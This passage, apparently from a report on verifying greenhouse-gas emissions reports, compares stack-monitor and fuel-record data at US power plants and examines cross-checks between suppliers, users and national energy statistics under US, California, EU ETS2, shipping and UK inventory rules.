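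Quick's results also show why a matching total is weak evidence about any one plant. If 210 plants of equal size each had an independent error of ±10.8 percent, their total would be accurate to about ±0.7 percent. A regulator who saw the two totals agree that closely might overestimate the accuracy of the individual monitors. The regulator could also miss a plant that reported half its true emissions, because that would lower the total by only a quarter of a percent.

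### Which record was wrong

Quick divided each plant's emissions by the electricity it generated so that he could compare large and small plants and find out which record was wrong. The average rates were almost identical, at 2,062 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour from the monitors and 2,074 from the fuel records. But the monitor rates varied more from plant to plant, with a standard deviation of 178 pounds, compared with 137 for the fuel rates.

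Quick then fitted one straight line to predict monitor rates from fuel rates and another to predict fuel rates from monitor rates. Random error in the predictor, plotted on the horizontal axis, spreads the points sideways and flattens the line, an effect known as attenuation bias. The first line had a slope of 1.01, so it showed no flattening, but the second had a slope of 0.60. He concluded that most of the error lay in the monitors.

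Kevin Gurney, an atmospheric scientist then at Arizona State University, and his colleagues disagreed in an exchange of letters. They argued that the slopes showed only that one set of figures varied more than the other. Quick quotes their objection in his first reply: "we have no knowledge of the true variation." The monitors might have recorded real differences between plants that the fuel data missed. On the arithmetic they were right, because each slope follows from the correlation, r, and the two standard deviations:

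slope for predicting fuel rates = r × (137 ÷ 178) = 0.78 × 0.77 = 0.60

slope for predicting monitor rates = r × (178 ÷ 137) = 0.78 × 1.30 = 1.01

Still, the monitors are more likely to be at fault than the fuel data. If the monitors were exactly right and the fuel figures had random errors, the fuel figures would vary more than the monitor figures, but they vary less. The fuel data could be mainly at fault only if they understated real differences between plants, as they might if someone had used average values for different coals. Quick estimated his emission factors, but he put the resulting error at ±1.3 percent, far less than the differences he was trying to explain.

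In a second reply, Quick reported that the two records agree more closely at plants with several monitors. Random monitor errors would produce this pattern, because they partly cancel when there are several monitors. The finding supports his case, but these plants are probably also larger and receive more coal shipments, so their fuel figures may be more accurate too.

Quick also found that the gap varied with the method used to test the flow meters. He compared 112 plants that had each used a single method. Those tested with method 2 reported significantly more carbon dioxide than their fuel implied, and those tested with some of the newer variants reported significantly less. Errors in the fuel data would be unlikely to vary with the flow test in this way. But flow bias accounted for less than half of the extra variation in the monitor rates. Quick could not explain the rest, though he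 suggested that random error in the yearly or twice-yearly flow tests might contribute.

Earlier studies cited by Quick reached different conclusions. Tests by Evans and colleagues (2009) suggested that monitors were more accurate than fuel calculations, while Zimmerman (2009) found both methods prone to error. Both studies used tests of varying length on units at unnamed plants, so their results are hard to check against public records. They are a reason not to assume that monitors are always less accurate than fuel data, but Quick's evidence is stronger for large US coal plants as a group.

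### How accurate the fuel figures are

Quick also estimated the error of the fuel calculation by adding up its parts:

| Source of error | Size | Effect of more shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a delivery | ±0.25% | Shrinks |
| Taking a coal sample | ±1.0% on average | Shrinks |
| Measuring its heating value | ±1.0% on average | Shrinks |
| Estimating the emission factor | ±1.3% | None |
| Surveying the stockpile | ±5% per survey | None |

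The weighing error is the tolerance for commercial scales. The sampling error arises because a few scoops may contain more or less ash than the rest of the shipment, and more ash means less energy. The laboratory then burns the sample in a calorimeter, which it calibrates with a compound whose heat of combustion is known. For a typical shipment, these errors combine to about ±2.0 percent of emissions. Over 100 shipments, the sampling and heating-value errors shrink to ±0.1 percent each, and the total falls to about ±1.4 percent, almost all of it from the emission factor.

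For the 210 plants, the minimum error ranged from ±1.3 to ±7.2 percent and averaged ±1.6 percent. Quick's formula gives the highest figure when nearly all the coal burned is recorded as a stock adjustment and hardly any as deliveries. Some plants' delivery records can have large gaps because their coal comes through terminals and transfer stations, which did not report consistently.

Quick's estimate of the stockpile error is probably too low. He combined two survey errors of ±5 percent into ±7.1 percent and applied that to the change in the stock, but each survey's error is a percentage of the whole pile. The imaginary power station started the year with 200,000 tonnes of coal and ended with 150,000. By Quick's method, the uncertainty is 7.1 percent of the 50,000-tonne change, or about 3,500 tonnes. But a 5 percent error is 10,000 tonnes in the first survey and 7,500 in the second, which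 combine to 12,500. With 100 shipments, this raises the plant's fuel-side error from about 1.4 percent to about 1.8 percent.

The calculation also leaves out some biases. Plants that use limestone to remove sulfur from their flue gas release extra carbon dioxide, which made Quick's fuel figures 0.4 percent too low on average and up to 3.2 percent too low at individual plants. Carbon left in the ash made the figures an estimated 0.3 to 4.4 percent too high.

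None of this shows that the monitors were accurate. The two records would contribute equally to the disagreement if each had an error of about ±7.6 percent. In his second reply, Quick tested errors much larger than he thought likely, ±5 percent for weighing each shipment and ±15 percent for each stock survey. The average fuel-side error rose only to ±2.7 percent. Even when he rounded that up to 3 percent, the implied monitor error was still ±10.4 percent, compared with his original estimate of ±10.6 percent.

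An error of that size would weaken the mass-balance check. If the monitor in the first worked example had an uncertainty of 10.6 percent instead of 5 percent, the tolerance would double to about 0.25 Mt, and the report the regulator flagged would pass.

Quick suggested scaling the monitor's hourly readings so that they add up to the annual fuel figure. This would combine the fuel record's better total with the monitor's better timing, which makes sense for researchers who need hourly emissions. A regulator should also keep the original readings, because scaling forces the two totals to match, so neither record can then be used to check the other.

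### Later comparisons

Gurney and his colleagues compared the same two federal data sets in a 2016 study. Across all US plants, the median difference was less than 3 percent, according to Arizona State University's *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016). But monthly differences reached ±13 percent at a fifth of the plants and ±6 percent at half. The researchers were concerned about the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule, then held up in court, that set emission-rate targets for states. In a third of the states, the difference between the data sets was more than 10 percent of the state's required reduction. Gurney thought recalibration, better instruments and more openness from power companies could fix the problem.

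The differences can also persist from year to year. SACE, an advocacy group in the southeastern US, compared the energy in the fuel that plants reported to EPA and to EIA from 2011 to 2014. In SACE's *Big Errors in Measuring Carbon Emissions from Power Plants* (2016), the EPA figure for one unit at the Roxboro plant in North Carolina is 9 to 15 percent below the EIA figure in all four years. For a unit at the Scherer plant in Georgia, the EPA figure is 5 to 12 percent above. Adding several years together would not cancel out such differences. SACE could not explain the pattern, and EPA told it that the agency did not cross-reference its data with EIA's.

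Many of the largest gaps may come from mismatched records rather than faulty instruments. *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019) covers 1,065 plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons in 2013. The study corrected the fuel figures for inaccurate emission factors, biomass and the materials used to remove sulfur, and corrected the monitor data for boilers missing from the reports. These corrections brought the two data sets closer together, but random differences remained. About 11 percent of the plants had errors that the researchers could not correct objectively, and the gaps at some of these plants exceeded 20 percent. The causes included missing boilers, misidentified plants and figures for different periods. A regulator should therefore check that both records cover the same boilers over the same months before it suspects a flow meter.

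Even careful use of both sources leaves considerable uncertainty. Gurney's laboratory later built a database of US power plants and cross-calibrated it with EPA and Department of Energy data. Its figures still have an uncertainty of about 15 percent, according to Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*. EIA (2025) published a joint report with EPA on harmonizing the two agencies' figures.

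Two government databases can also agree without confirming that a plant's emissions figure is accurate. Power stations covered by EPA's acid rain program report their annual carbon dioxide emissions to that program. EPA explains that they must report the same figure to the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, converted from short tons to metric tons. A match shows that the plant converted the units correctly, but it doesn't test whether the monitor was accurate.

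### The EU's corroborating calculation

In the EU, operators that report emissions using stack monitors must make the comparison themselves by calculating the year's emissions for the same chimneys and fuels. The calculation does not have to meet any accuracy tier. In the European Commission's example of a plant that burns lignite, an employee adds up the tonnes on the invoices and multiplies the total by the default heating value and emission factor. If the result differs from the monitor's by more than 5 percent, the employee and the person who maintains the monitor go through its results week by week and correct any problems they find. The 5 percent threshold is part of the example, and the rules do not set a general limit.

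Default values make this a rough test. If the plant's lignite contains 13 GJ per tonne instead of the default 11.9, the calculation will be about 8 percent too low. A monitor that also reads 8 percent low will match it, so the check will miss the error. If the lignite contains only 10.5 GJ per tonne, the calculation will be 13 percent too high, and a monitor that is working properly will appear to read low. The check is much more useful if a plant that already tests its fuel in a laboratory uses its own values.

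When the two figures disagree, the operator still reports the monitor's figure, provided the operator followed its approved monitoring plan. The calculation serves only as a plausibility check. If the operator has not explained a large difference by the time the verifier arrives, the verifier may take larger samples, interview more staff, check the logs for equipment failures, and compare emissions with production and energy use. By contrast, if the yearly laboratory test shows that the monitor no longer meets its accuracy tier, the operator must repair and recalibrate it or report that it is using a lower tier, and the operator may have to adjust its figures upward.

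The regulator may never see the disagreement, because operators only have to make the calculation available to the verifier. The European Commission's reporting template has a space for the calculated result, but the rules do not require operators to fill it in. A regulator that wants to look for patterns across plants, as Quick did in the US, would have to ask for the results.

### When operators can choose a method

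An operator that can choose between a monitor and a fuel calculation can pick whichever gives the lower figure. US coal units have to use monitors, but Ackerman and Sundquist note that oil and gas units and small plants could use either method. The EU gives the two methods equal status. An operator there that wants to use a monitor has to show that the monitor meets the required tier, but not that it is more accurate than a calculation. The European Commission suggests that operators choose the method that gives more reliable results with less risk of error, which leaves room for judgment.

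If Quick's 210 plants were the same size and each could report the lower of its two figures, the differences he found would put their total about 2 percent below the total from either record. No plant would have burned less coal or falsified a reading. About one plant in three could lower its figure by more than 5 percent by choosing one method over the other. A plant that must use a monitor may still have some choice over the flow test, and Quick's results suggest that this choice can also change the total.

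A plant can gain even more by switching methods at the right moment. In 2016, EPA was proposing to allocate allowances based on plants' past reported emissions. SACE pointed out that a plant with a high monitor figure could therefore receive more allowances. If it could later report from its fuel records instead, its emissions would appear to fall. The Scherer unit could have shown a reduction of 5 to 11 percent this way.

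EU operators can't make this choice every year, because the regulator has to approve the monitoring plan that fixes the method. But an operator that has made the corroborating calculation for several years knows which method usually gives the lower figure. When an operator asks to change methods, the regulator should therefore ask for both sets of results for all those years.

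## Matching what suppliers sold with what users reported

A plant usually runs its own chimney monitor and coal scale and keeps its own invoices. The supplier has a separate record of the same fuel. If both must report the amount of fuel to an authority, the authority can compare the two figures, so the plant can no longer hide a delivery by leaving out an invoice.

### How an authority matches two reports

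The imaginary heating plant reported that it received 150,000 tonnes of coal. Suppose that its supplier, which weighs the coal as it loads the trains at the mine, reports selling the plant 155,500 tonnes. The authority first has to establish that both reports are about the same site. Names are unreliable for this, because a plant may change owners or have its bills sent to a head office, so a permit, account or meter number works better. The authority then converts both figures to the same units and the same condition of the fuel, such as wet coal, and adjusts them to the same period:

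| Step | Coal |
|---|---|
| Supplier's reported sales to the plant | 155,500 t |
| Less trains still on their way on December 31 | −3,000 t |
| Plus trains on their way a year earlier | +1,000 t |
| Deliveries implied by the supplier's report | 153,500 t |
| Deliveries reported by the plant | 150,000 t |
| Gap | 3,500 t |

If each scale is accurate to ±1 percent over the year, the tolerance is about 2,100 tonnes. The gap is larger than that and corresponds to about 8,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The plant may have failed to record a trainload, the supplier may have charged another customer's coal to this account, or one of the scales may be faulty. The comparison can reveal a faulty scale at the plant's gate only because the supplier weighed the coal separately at the mine.

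Matching deliveries to the supplier's sales records checks only part of a plant's reported fuel use, because the supplier can't confirm how much fuel the plant took from its stockpile or sent to a neighboring site.

The authority also needs a rule for fuel it can't match. It can ask both companies for an explanation, but they may be slow to give one. Or it can count the fuel against one of them until somebody shows where it went, which gives that company a reason to find out.

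### Gas distributors in the United States

The US reporting program covers gas distributors as well as the plants that burn the gas. A distributor must report if it delivers at least 460 million cubic feet a year in total. It must also report the carbon dioxide associated with its deliveries to each customer that takes at least that much (EPA 2018). Burning 460 million cubic feet releases about 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the level at which many facilities must start reporting. A large customer that appears in a distributor's report should therefore usually have a report of its own.

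The distributor identifies each of these customers by name, address and meter number. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also called for the customer's EIA identification number, if the distributor knew it. That number would make a power station easier to find in other federal data. Deliveries include gas that the distributor carries but does not own, so a factory that buys its gas from a marketer still appears on the list.

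A large user can be left off the list if it has several meters. Under the rule, as republished by CustomsMobile, the distributor applies the threshold to the whole facility. But if the distributor can't tell from its own information how much gas the facility receives, it applies the threshold to each meter separately. A factory with two meters, each recording 300 million cubic feet, would emit about 33,000 tonnes from its gas and might not be listed.

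Gas delivered to customers directly from a long-distance pipeline is a bigger gap. EPA does not count pipelines that deliver straight to major industrial users as distributors, so no distributor reports this gas. Large power stations and chemical plants are among the users most likely to be supplied this way.

EPA does not keep the fuel quantity for many facilities, so it may have to compare the distributor's carbon dioxide figure with the facility's emissions from natural gas. These figures can differ for legitimate reasons: the distributor may have used a default emission factor while the facility measured the carbon content of its gas, or a chemical plant may have used some of the gas as a raw material instead of burning it.

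The distributor also estimates emissions from its small customers by subtracting its large deliveries and other outflows from the gas it received. If the result is negative, the distributor enters zero, according to the text of the rule published by J. J. Keller, a compliance company. A negative result is a sign of an error, because it means the recorded outflows exceeded the recorded supply. Entering zero keeps an impossible number out of the emissions total but also removes evidence of the error from that line of the report.

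Neither EPA nor California appears to have published figures on how often distributors' and customers' reports agree. EPA may soon be unable to make the comparison, because a rule it proposed in September 2025 would end reporting by suppliers and by most facilities.

### How California avoids charging twice

California's rules cover smaller companies and more types of supplier than the federal rules. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, most suppliers must report if burning their fuel would release at least 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. These suppliers include interstate and intrastate pipelines as well as distributors, so the rules cover direct pipeline connections that the federal definition leaves out. Many industrial facilities must also report if they emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year, and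 refineries and cement plants must report whatever their size.

Under the California Code of Regulations, gas customers report details that help with the matching: their supplier's name, their customer and account numbers, and the energy billed for the year. The account number identifies the connection even if the factory and the utility use different names for the site. Because customers report billed energy, the state does not have to guess the temperature or heating value needed to convert a volume of gas into energy.

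The state also needs to match the reports to decide who owes allowances. In its emissions trading system, now called Cap-and-Invest, a gas supplier is responsible for the emissions from the gas it delivers, except gas delivered to facilities that owe allowances themselves. Suppose a utility's gas produces 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which 2 million come from such facilities. The utility owes allowances for the other 3 million. If the state fails to deduct the gas delivered to a covered factory that emits 40,000 tonnes, the factory and the utility both owe allowances for those tonnes, while if it deducts gas delivered to a factory that isn't covered, no one owes allowances for the emissions from that gas.

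Some of these errors are more likely to be discovered than others. A utility that pays for a customer's emissions has reason to complain, and so does a customer who finds the cost on its bill. When the state deducts too much, both companies benefit, so the state should check the deductions more closely than the charges.

California applies similar logic to a separate fee on emissions. It calculates what a gas utility would owe, then subtracts the liability for gas delivered to power stations that are the utility's customers. For gas that comes directly from an interstate pipeline, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 17 § 95204* generally requires the user to report the metered amount. Users that produce gas on their own site must report that too, but there is no seller's figure to confirm theirs.

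### Europe's second trading system

The EU is building two-sided reporting into ETS2, a new emissions trading system for buildings, road transport and small industry. The existing system regulates the plants that burn the fuel. Doing the same for cars and home boilers would require reports from millions of people, so ETS2 regulates the companies that supply the fuel.

The supplier's obligation begins when it releases fuel for consumption, a term that ETS2 takes from excise law. For petrol, this is typically when the fuel leaves a tax warehouse, where companies can store it before tax is due. In Ireland, the regulated companies are generally those already registered for taxes on oil, gas or solid fuel, according to the Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026). ETS2 also covers fuel that is exempt from energy tax, but not peat, solid biomass or charcoal.

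Suppliers can use the same measurements for ETS2 as for tax. If the same company reports under both systems and weights-and-measures law covers its meters, the European Commission treats the data as meeting the highest accuracy tier, without a separate uncertainty assessment. This saves work, and a supplier that reports less fuel to the climate regulator than to the tax office has to explain the difference. But if a meter reads low, both figures will be too low.

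Suppliers have had to monitor their emissions since January 2025, although they don't yet have to pay for them. Trading was due to begin in 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) provided for a one-year delay, which did not affect monitoring and reporting. As of November 2026, the start date was still 2028. Some governments wanted to postpone it again. German chancellor Friedrich Merz opposed this in a letter, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). Eight countries also opposed further delay, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

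### Who finally burned the fuel

A supplier knows how much diesel it released, but may not know whether a truck or a farm tractor burned it. ETS2 covers road transport but generally not agriculture, so the supplier multiplies the amount of each fuel by a scope factor, which is the share (from 0 to 1) burned in sectors that ETS2 covers.

The European Commission ranks the methods for finding this share:

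| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Physical separation | A pipeline that serves only households |
| 3 | Chemical properties | Fuel with too much sulfur for small boilers |
| 3 | EU tax marker | Marked gas oil sold at a reduced tax rate |
| 3 | Reports from plants in the main ETS | A power station confirms how much gas it burned |
| 2 | Chain of contracts and invoices | A farmer declares the use, and each trader passes this on |
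| 2 | National marker or dye | A color required by one country |
| 2 | Indirect evidence | Gas pressure or the customer's pattern of use |
| 1 | Default value | A factor of 1 for all the fuel |

Suppliers that rely on indirect evidence can put customers in the wrong group. For example, a supplier that treats every large gas user as a factory outside ETS2 will also exclude large office buildings that should be included. A default factor below 1 might give a better total, but it can't show which customers should bear the carbon cost. After 2026, suppliers can use such a factor only for very small fuel streams, or where almost all or almost none of the fuel falls under ETS2.

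Customers covered by ETS2 have no reason to prove that they are covered, because they pay the carbon cost either way. The European Commission therefore suggests that suppliers collect declarations from customers outside the system, such as farmers. But a false declaration benefits both sides, since the buyer gets cheaper fuel and the supplier needs fewer allowances. A central register of exempt customers would make false declarations harder, as would inspectors who test vehicles for marked fuel.

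### Two reports on the same delivery

ETS2 comes closest to the coal example when a supplier sells to a plant in the main ETS. The plant must name its fuel suppliers and state how much it acquired from each and how much it used in activities covered by the main system. The supplier must list its deliveries to each plant, with the plant's name, address and identification number. Plants first gave this information by March 31, 2025, without verification, and verified figures were due a year later. Suppliers' reports are due by April 30, so they have about a month to resolve differences.

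The supplier can apply a factor of 0 only to fuel that the plant confirms it used. Suppose the supplier delivers 15 million cubic meters of gas to the heating plant, but the plant confirms only 14 million. The emissions from the remaining million cubic meters, about 2,020 tonnes of carbon dioxide, stay in the supplier's ETS2 total. Once trading starts, the supplier will need allowances for those emissions, so it has a strong reason to ask the plant what happened to the gas.

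The plant has one extra year to burn fuel it keeps in storage. If it buys 500 tonnes of gas oil and burns 400, the supplier can initially deduct all 500. If the plant does not confirm the following year that it burned the other 100 tonnes, the supplier must add them to that year's report, which raises its reported emissions by about 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

These rules also weaken the plant's incentive to understate its fuel use. If the plant leaves out a million cubic meters of gas, it needs 2,020 fewer allowances in the main ETS, but its supplier needs 2,020 more in ETS2 and will probably pass on the cost. The plant gains only if ETS2 allowances are cheaper than those in the main ETS. ETS2 allowances cost nothing until trading starts, so early reports are a weaker test than later ones should be. The plant and the supplier could still both gain by leaving the delivery out of both their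 reports.

Intermediaries make the matching much harder. A trader may buy diesel from five suppliers, mix it in one tank and sell it to both power stations and filling stations. The power station knows the trader but not the original suppliers, so every company in the chain has to pass the information along. If a supplier shows that this is impossible or unreasonably expensive, it can use a factor of 1. The power station may then pay for the same carbon in both systems, although its government can compensate it. This avoids missing emissions but counts some twice.

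Household gas creates a timing problem because the network company may read a meter only once a year, after the supplier has filed its report. In the European Commission's example, a supplier reports 2,500 kWh for 2024 and later learns that the reading was 2,300. Its best estimate for 2025 is also 2,300, but it reports 2,100 to correct the earlier excess. Comparing either year alone would show a false discrepancy, although the two-year total is correct.

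The European Environment Agency (2025) put the total from the first supplier reports at about 974 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the reports were still unverified. According to the European Commission's *the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), average reported emissions from 2024 to 2026 will determine the cap from 2028. Suppliers as a group could therefore gain from reporting too much before trading starts and too little afterward. Any one supplier would have little effect on the cap, but a regulator should be suspicious of a sudden fall in reported emissions in 2028.

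### Bunker delivery notes

When a ship takes on fuel, known as bunkers, the supplier issues a bunker delivery note listing the ship, port, date, fuel type, quantity and density. International pollution rules require the ship to keep the note, and the supplier a copy, for three years. An inspector can compare the two, although the supplier does not routinely send its copy to a climate regulator.

Shipping entered the main ETS in 2024, initially for cargo and passenger ships above 5,000 gross tonnage. Companies must surrender allowances for 40 percent of their 2024 emissions, 70 percent for 2025 and 100 percent for 2026. EU rules permit four methods of monitoring:

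- delivery notes combined with periodic tank readings
- regular readings of all the fuel tanks
- flow meters on the engines and other equipment that burns fuel
- direct measurement of carbon dioxide in the exhaust

The first method is the same stock calculation that a coal plant uses. Suppose a ship starts the year with 800 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, takes on 12,000 and ends with 700. It appears to have burned 12,100 tonnes, but its flow meters recorded 11,700. If the delivery total and the meters are each accurate to ±1 percent, and each tank reading to ±3 percent, the combined tolerance is about 170 tonnes. The 400-tonne gap is too large for measurement error to explain, and corresponds to about 1,250 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

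One possible explanation is that the supplier delivered less than it billed. To check a delivery, the crew measures the depth of fuel in the tank, looks up the corresponding volume in a table and multiplies it by the density to get the mass. Heavy fuel oil expands by about 0.07 percent per degree Celsius, so a temperature error of 10 degrees changes the result by about 0.7 percent. Air bubbles in the fuel can also raise the level and make the delivery look larger. Since 2017, Singapore has required suppliers of marine fuel oil to use mass flow meters, which avoid the conversion from volume to mass.

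The ship may also have used fuel that its meters did not record, for example in a boiler. Or the crew may have removed water and sludge from the oil before it reached the meters. In that case, the tank balance would count the water and sludge as fuel burned, so the flow meters would give the better estimate of emissions.

As with coal, buyer and seller have opposing interests in the quantity billed. A shipowner that reports from delivery notes also has to buy allowances for any fuel it paid for but never received. The EU publishes each ship's annual fuel consumption and monitoring method but not the amounts on its delivery notes, so outsiders can't use these data to measure the typical gap between consumption and deliveries. Quick was able to measure the typical gap between monitors and fuel records at US power stations.

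Even a perfect match on annual fuel would not confirm how many allowances the company owes. The ETS covers all emissions from voyages between ports in the European Economic Area, half of those from voyages into or out of it, and none from voyages elsewhere. If the company recorded 500 tonnes of heavy fuel oil burned between two European ports as burned between two Asian ports, it would owe about 1,560 fewer allowances once the full obligation applied. Its annual total would still match the delivery notes. To find the error, the verifier would need the ship's logbook and tank or meter readings for each voyage.

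### Access to tax records

Fuel tax returns could provide another check on suppliers, and tax offices already have their own reasons to look for unreported sales. But a climate regulator may not be allowed to see the returns. In the United States, section 6103 of the tax code keeps them confidential unless the law makes an exception. Germany's tax code also generally bars officials from disclosing them. A country that wants its climate regulator to use the returns may therefore have to change its tax law first.

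A regulator can partly avoid this problem by asking the supplier for the documents. Under EU rules, suppliers must keep the relevant data for ten years and give the verifier and the regulator access to them, as the Irish EPA's *Principles of Monitoring and Reporting by ETS2 Regulated Entities* explains. The supplier's copy of a tax return is weaker evidence than the tax office's, because a supplier that falsified its emissions report could also alter its copy of the return. Where the law permits, the tax office could instead tell the regulator whether the two quantities match without disclosing the rest of the return.

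The comparison has to use the total fuel released, before the supplier applies the scope factor. Otherwise a supplier that sells mostly to farmers would appear to have reported far too little. Comparing the reports also can't detect fuel that the supplier hides from the tax office. A supplier that sells a tanker of diesel for cash and records it nowhere avoids both the tax and the carbon cost, and can share the savings with the buyer. The two reports would still match, so the authority would need a record from further up the supply chain, such as the refinery's output or the import declaration, to find the missing diesel.

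## Comparing facility totals with national energy statistics

National energy statistics draw on refinery output and import records, so they may include fuel that both buyer and seller left out of their reports. A regulator can add up the emissions reported by all the plants in an industry and compare the total with the emissions implied by the national figures. This can reveal fuel that a whole industry has failed to report, but only if the statistics are accurate. In China, emissions calculated from two sets of official energy figures for 2010 differed by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

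### Two calculations for one country

Countries calculate their emissions with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body. One method, the reference approach, starts from the country's fuel supply, known as apparent consumption:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international transport − additions to stock

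With every quantity in units of energy, the emissions are:

emissions = sum over all fuels of (apparent consumption − fuel used as raw material) × emission factor × oxidation factor

The other method, the sectoral approach, starts from what each type of user burned:

emissions = sum over all sectors and fuels of fuel burned × emission factor × oxidation factor

The reference approach counts crude oil when a company pumps or imports it, so it doesn't count the gasoline that a domestic refinery makes from that oil. For refined products, it includes only trade, fuel for international transport and changes in stock.

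An imaginary country might have these figures, in petajoules (PJ, or million GJ):

| | Coal | Oil | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Imports | 250 | 1,300 | 500 |
| Exports | −50 | −300 | 0 |
| International transport | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Stock change | −20 | +10 | 0 |
| Apparent consumption | 580 | 960 | 800 |
| Used as raw material | 0 | −160 | −40 |
| Left to burn | 580 | 800 | 760 |
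| Emission factor (kg/GJ) | 94.6 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| Carbon dioxide (Mt) | 54.9 | 58.6 | 42.6 |

The reference total is 156.1 Mt. Suppose records show that the country's power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings burned 555 PJ of coal, 795 PJ of oil and 758 PJ of gas. The sectoral total is then 153.3 Mt, and the gap is 2.8 Mt, or 1.9 percent.

The IPCC's 2006 guidelines describe a gap of 5 percent or less as typical, so a country with a larger gap should look for the cause. This is a loose test for missing facilities, because 5 percent of this country's emissions is 7.7 Mt, about three times what the imaginary coal-fired power station in the first worked example emitted in a year. Comparing each fuel separately is more informative. For coal alone the gap is 4.5 percent, and the missing 25 PJ is the energy in a million tonnes of coal, nearly as much as that power station burned.

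Some of the gap comes from the methods themselves. Ricardo's *UK NID 2025* (2025), the British national inventory document, lists several causes. The reference approach uses average carbon factors where the sectoral approach uses detailed ones, and it leaves out some fuels. The inventory also departs from the national energy statistics in places, and those statistics don't balance exactly.

### Differences in scope

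Oil and gas that go into plastics, asphalt or fertilizer need to be treated separately. Under the IPCC's 1996 guidelines, countries assumed that a fixed share of the carbon stayed in the product. The default share was 100 percent for bitumen, 80 percent for naphtha used to make chemicals, 50 percent for lubricants and 33 percent for natural gas used as a raw material. Under the 2006 guidelines, countries leave all such fuel out of their combustion emissions and report any carbon dioxide it releases as industrial process emissions.

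The choice of rules can change a country's total a lot. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy data from governments, compares the two sets of rules in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Energy* (2026). Dutch combustion emissions for 2014 were 166.6 Mt under the old rules and 148.3 Mt under the new ones, a fall of 11 percent. The Netherlands has a large petrochemical industry, and the fall came from the change in rules rather than from plants cutting their emissions. Worldwide, the difference was 1.6 percent.

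This correction also creates a blind spot, because both approaches rely on the same figure for fuel used as raw material. If chemical companies in the imaginary country burned 10 PJ of the oil that they recorded as raw material, about 0.7 Mt of carbon dioxide would be missing from both totals, and the gap between them would stay the same.

The IEA also calculates each country's emissions from its own energy database, using default carbon factors. It expects its estimates to be within 5 to 10 percent of the official ones for most richer countries, and further off for some others. Part of the difference comes from fuel that governments don't disclose. The IEA has found that most countries treat military fuel use as confidential, so they merge it with other figures or leave it out.

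National statistics and facility reports may also cover different 12-month periods. India's energy data run from April to March. The IEA labels the year that began in April 2023 as 2023, while the Indian government labels it 2024, so figures with the same label cover different years. A regulator with facility reports for calendar years would have to adjust the data from either source before comparing them.

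### Statistical differences

An energy balance is a table that shows where a country's fuel came from and where it went. Because the two sides come from different surveys, they rarely match, and statisticians enter the remainder as a balancing item:

statistical difference = recorded supply − recorded use

In the imaginary country, the statistical difference for coal is 580 − 555 = 25 PJ. The reference approach counts this coal because it starts from supply, and the sectoral approach leaves it out because no user recorded burning it. The difference may come from weighing errors or from coal that was still on trains at the end of the year, but the balance would look the same if the power station had failed to report a million tonnes. The word "statistical" can make the difference sound like a harmless error even if nobody has established the cause.

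Records can also contain large errors when the statistical difference is small. If importers failed to declare 15 PJ of the coal that arrived, recorded supply would fall to 565 PJ and the difference to 10 PJ, even though the records would be less accurate. If importers and users left out the same coal, the difference would be zero.

Some energy balances show no difference between supply and use because statisticians calculate one group's use as the remainder. Suppose the imaginary country doesn't survey small businesses and assigns them all the coal that nobody else reported. The power station's missing coal would then be counted as theirs. The national total would be right, but a comparison of power station figures would reveal the missing coal only if the statisticians had their own record of deliveries to power stations.

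The UK has to make a similar allocation for gas oil, which fuels construction and farm machinery as well as boilers. Ricardo, the consultancy that compiles the inventory, makes a bottom-up estimate of how much gas oil the machinery used. Its next step depends on whether the energy statistics contain enough gas oil to cover that estimate.

A regulator could track statistical differences from year to year, as nuclear inspectors do with "material unaccounted for". If the difference for coal is positive in some years and negative in others, random error or timing is a likely cause. If it is positive every year, statisticians are probably overestimating supply or missing some users.

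### Matching British trading-system reports to the energy balance

Each year Ricardo compares the reports that plants file under the UK's emissions trading system with the *Digest of UK Energy Statistics*, the government's annual energy balance. It first assigns each plant to a sector in the balance. Some plants change sectors over time, because a few industrial plants have become power stations.

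Ricardo then assigns each reported fuel to a category in the statistics. This takes some judgment, because operators can describe their fuels however they like. In the early years, some wrote only "Fuel 1", so the compilers had to identify the fuel from its heating value and the site's later reports.

Ricardo then checks that each site's fuel-by-fuel emissions add up to its published total. It asks the regulator about large differences and ignores small ones. Once the data are consistent, it adds up the reports by sector and fuel and compares the totals with the energy balance.

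When a site's fuel quantity doesn't match the emissions it reported from that fuel, Ricardo generally keeps the emissions figure and changes the fuel quantity, because verifiers have checked the emissions. This is reasonable for compiling an inventory, but it weakens the comparison as a test of the reports. If a site understated its emissions but gave the right fuel quantity, Ricardo would generally replace the figure that showed the error.

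How well the sector totals should match depends on the trading system's coverage:

| Sector | Coverage by the trading system | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries, large power stations, steelworks, cement and lime works | All or nearly all sites | Totals should be close |
| Chemicals | Most fuel use | Reports may match or exceed the statistics |
| Paper, food and drink, metals | Larger sites only | Reports should be lower |

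In the last group, the facility reports set a minimum for the industry total. If food factories in the trading system report burning more gas than the statistics give for the whole food industry, either one of the records must be wrong or the two must be based on different definitions. If they report less, small factories outside the system may have burned the rest.

The fuel use that chemical plants report can exceed the figure in national statistics because many plants generate their own electricity. The energy balance lists fuel used for generation separately, but the trading-system reports don't show how much of a site's gas was used this way. If a chemical works burns 10 PJ of gas and uses 4 PJ of it to make electricity, its report includes all 10 PJ, but the balance may count only 6 PJ under the chemical sector.

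Changes to the trading system can also look like changes in emissions. Many British cement kilns did not report until 2008, and the rules for chemical plants changed in 2008 and again in 2013. Each time, the reported total rose because more sources were reporting. A regulator should therefore compare trends only for years with the same coverage.

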